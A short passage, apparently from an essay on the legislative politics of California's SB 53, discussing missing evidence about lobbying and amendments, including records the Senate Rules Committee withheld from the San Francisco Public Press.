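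Legislators' private reasons would be better evidence than these patterns. Opposition letters and staff memos would show whether lobbyists used the doomer charge in private, and whether anyone accepted a moderate bill because they feared a harsher one. Some of that material is unavailable. When the San Francisco Public Press requested records on SB 53, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld any direct communication with Wiener's office, as the law allowed. Interviews with the staff who negotiated the amendments could supply part of what is missing, if researchers reach them before they forget which objections changed the text.
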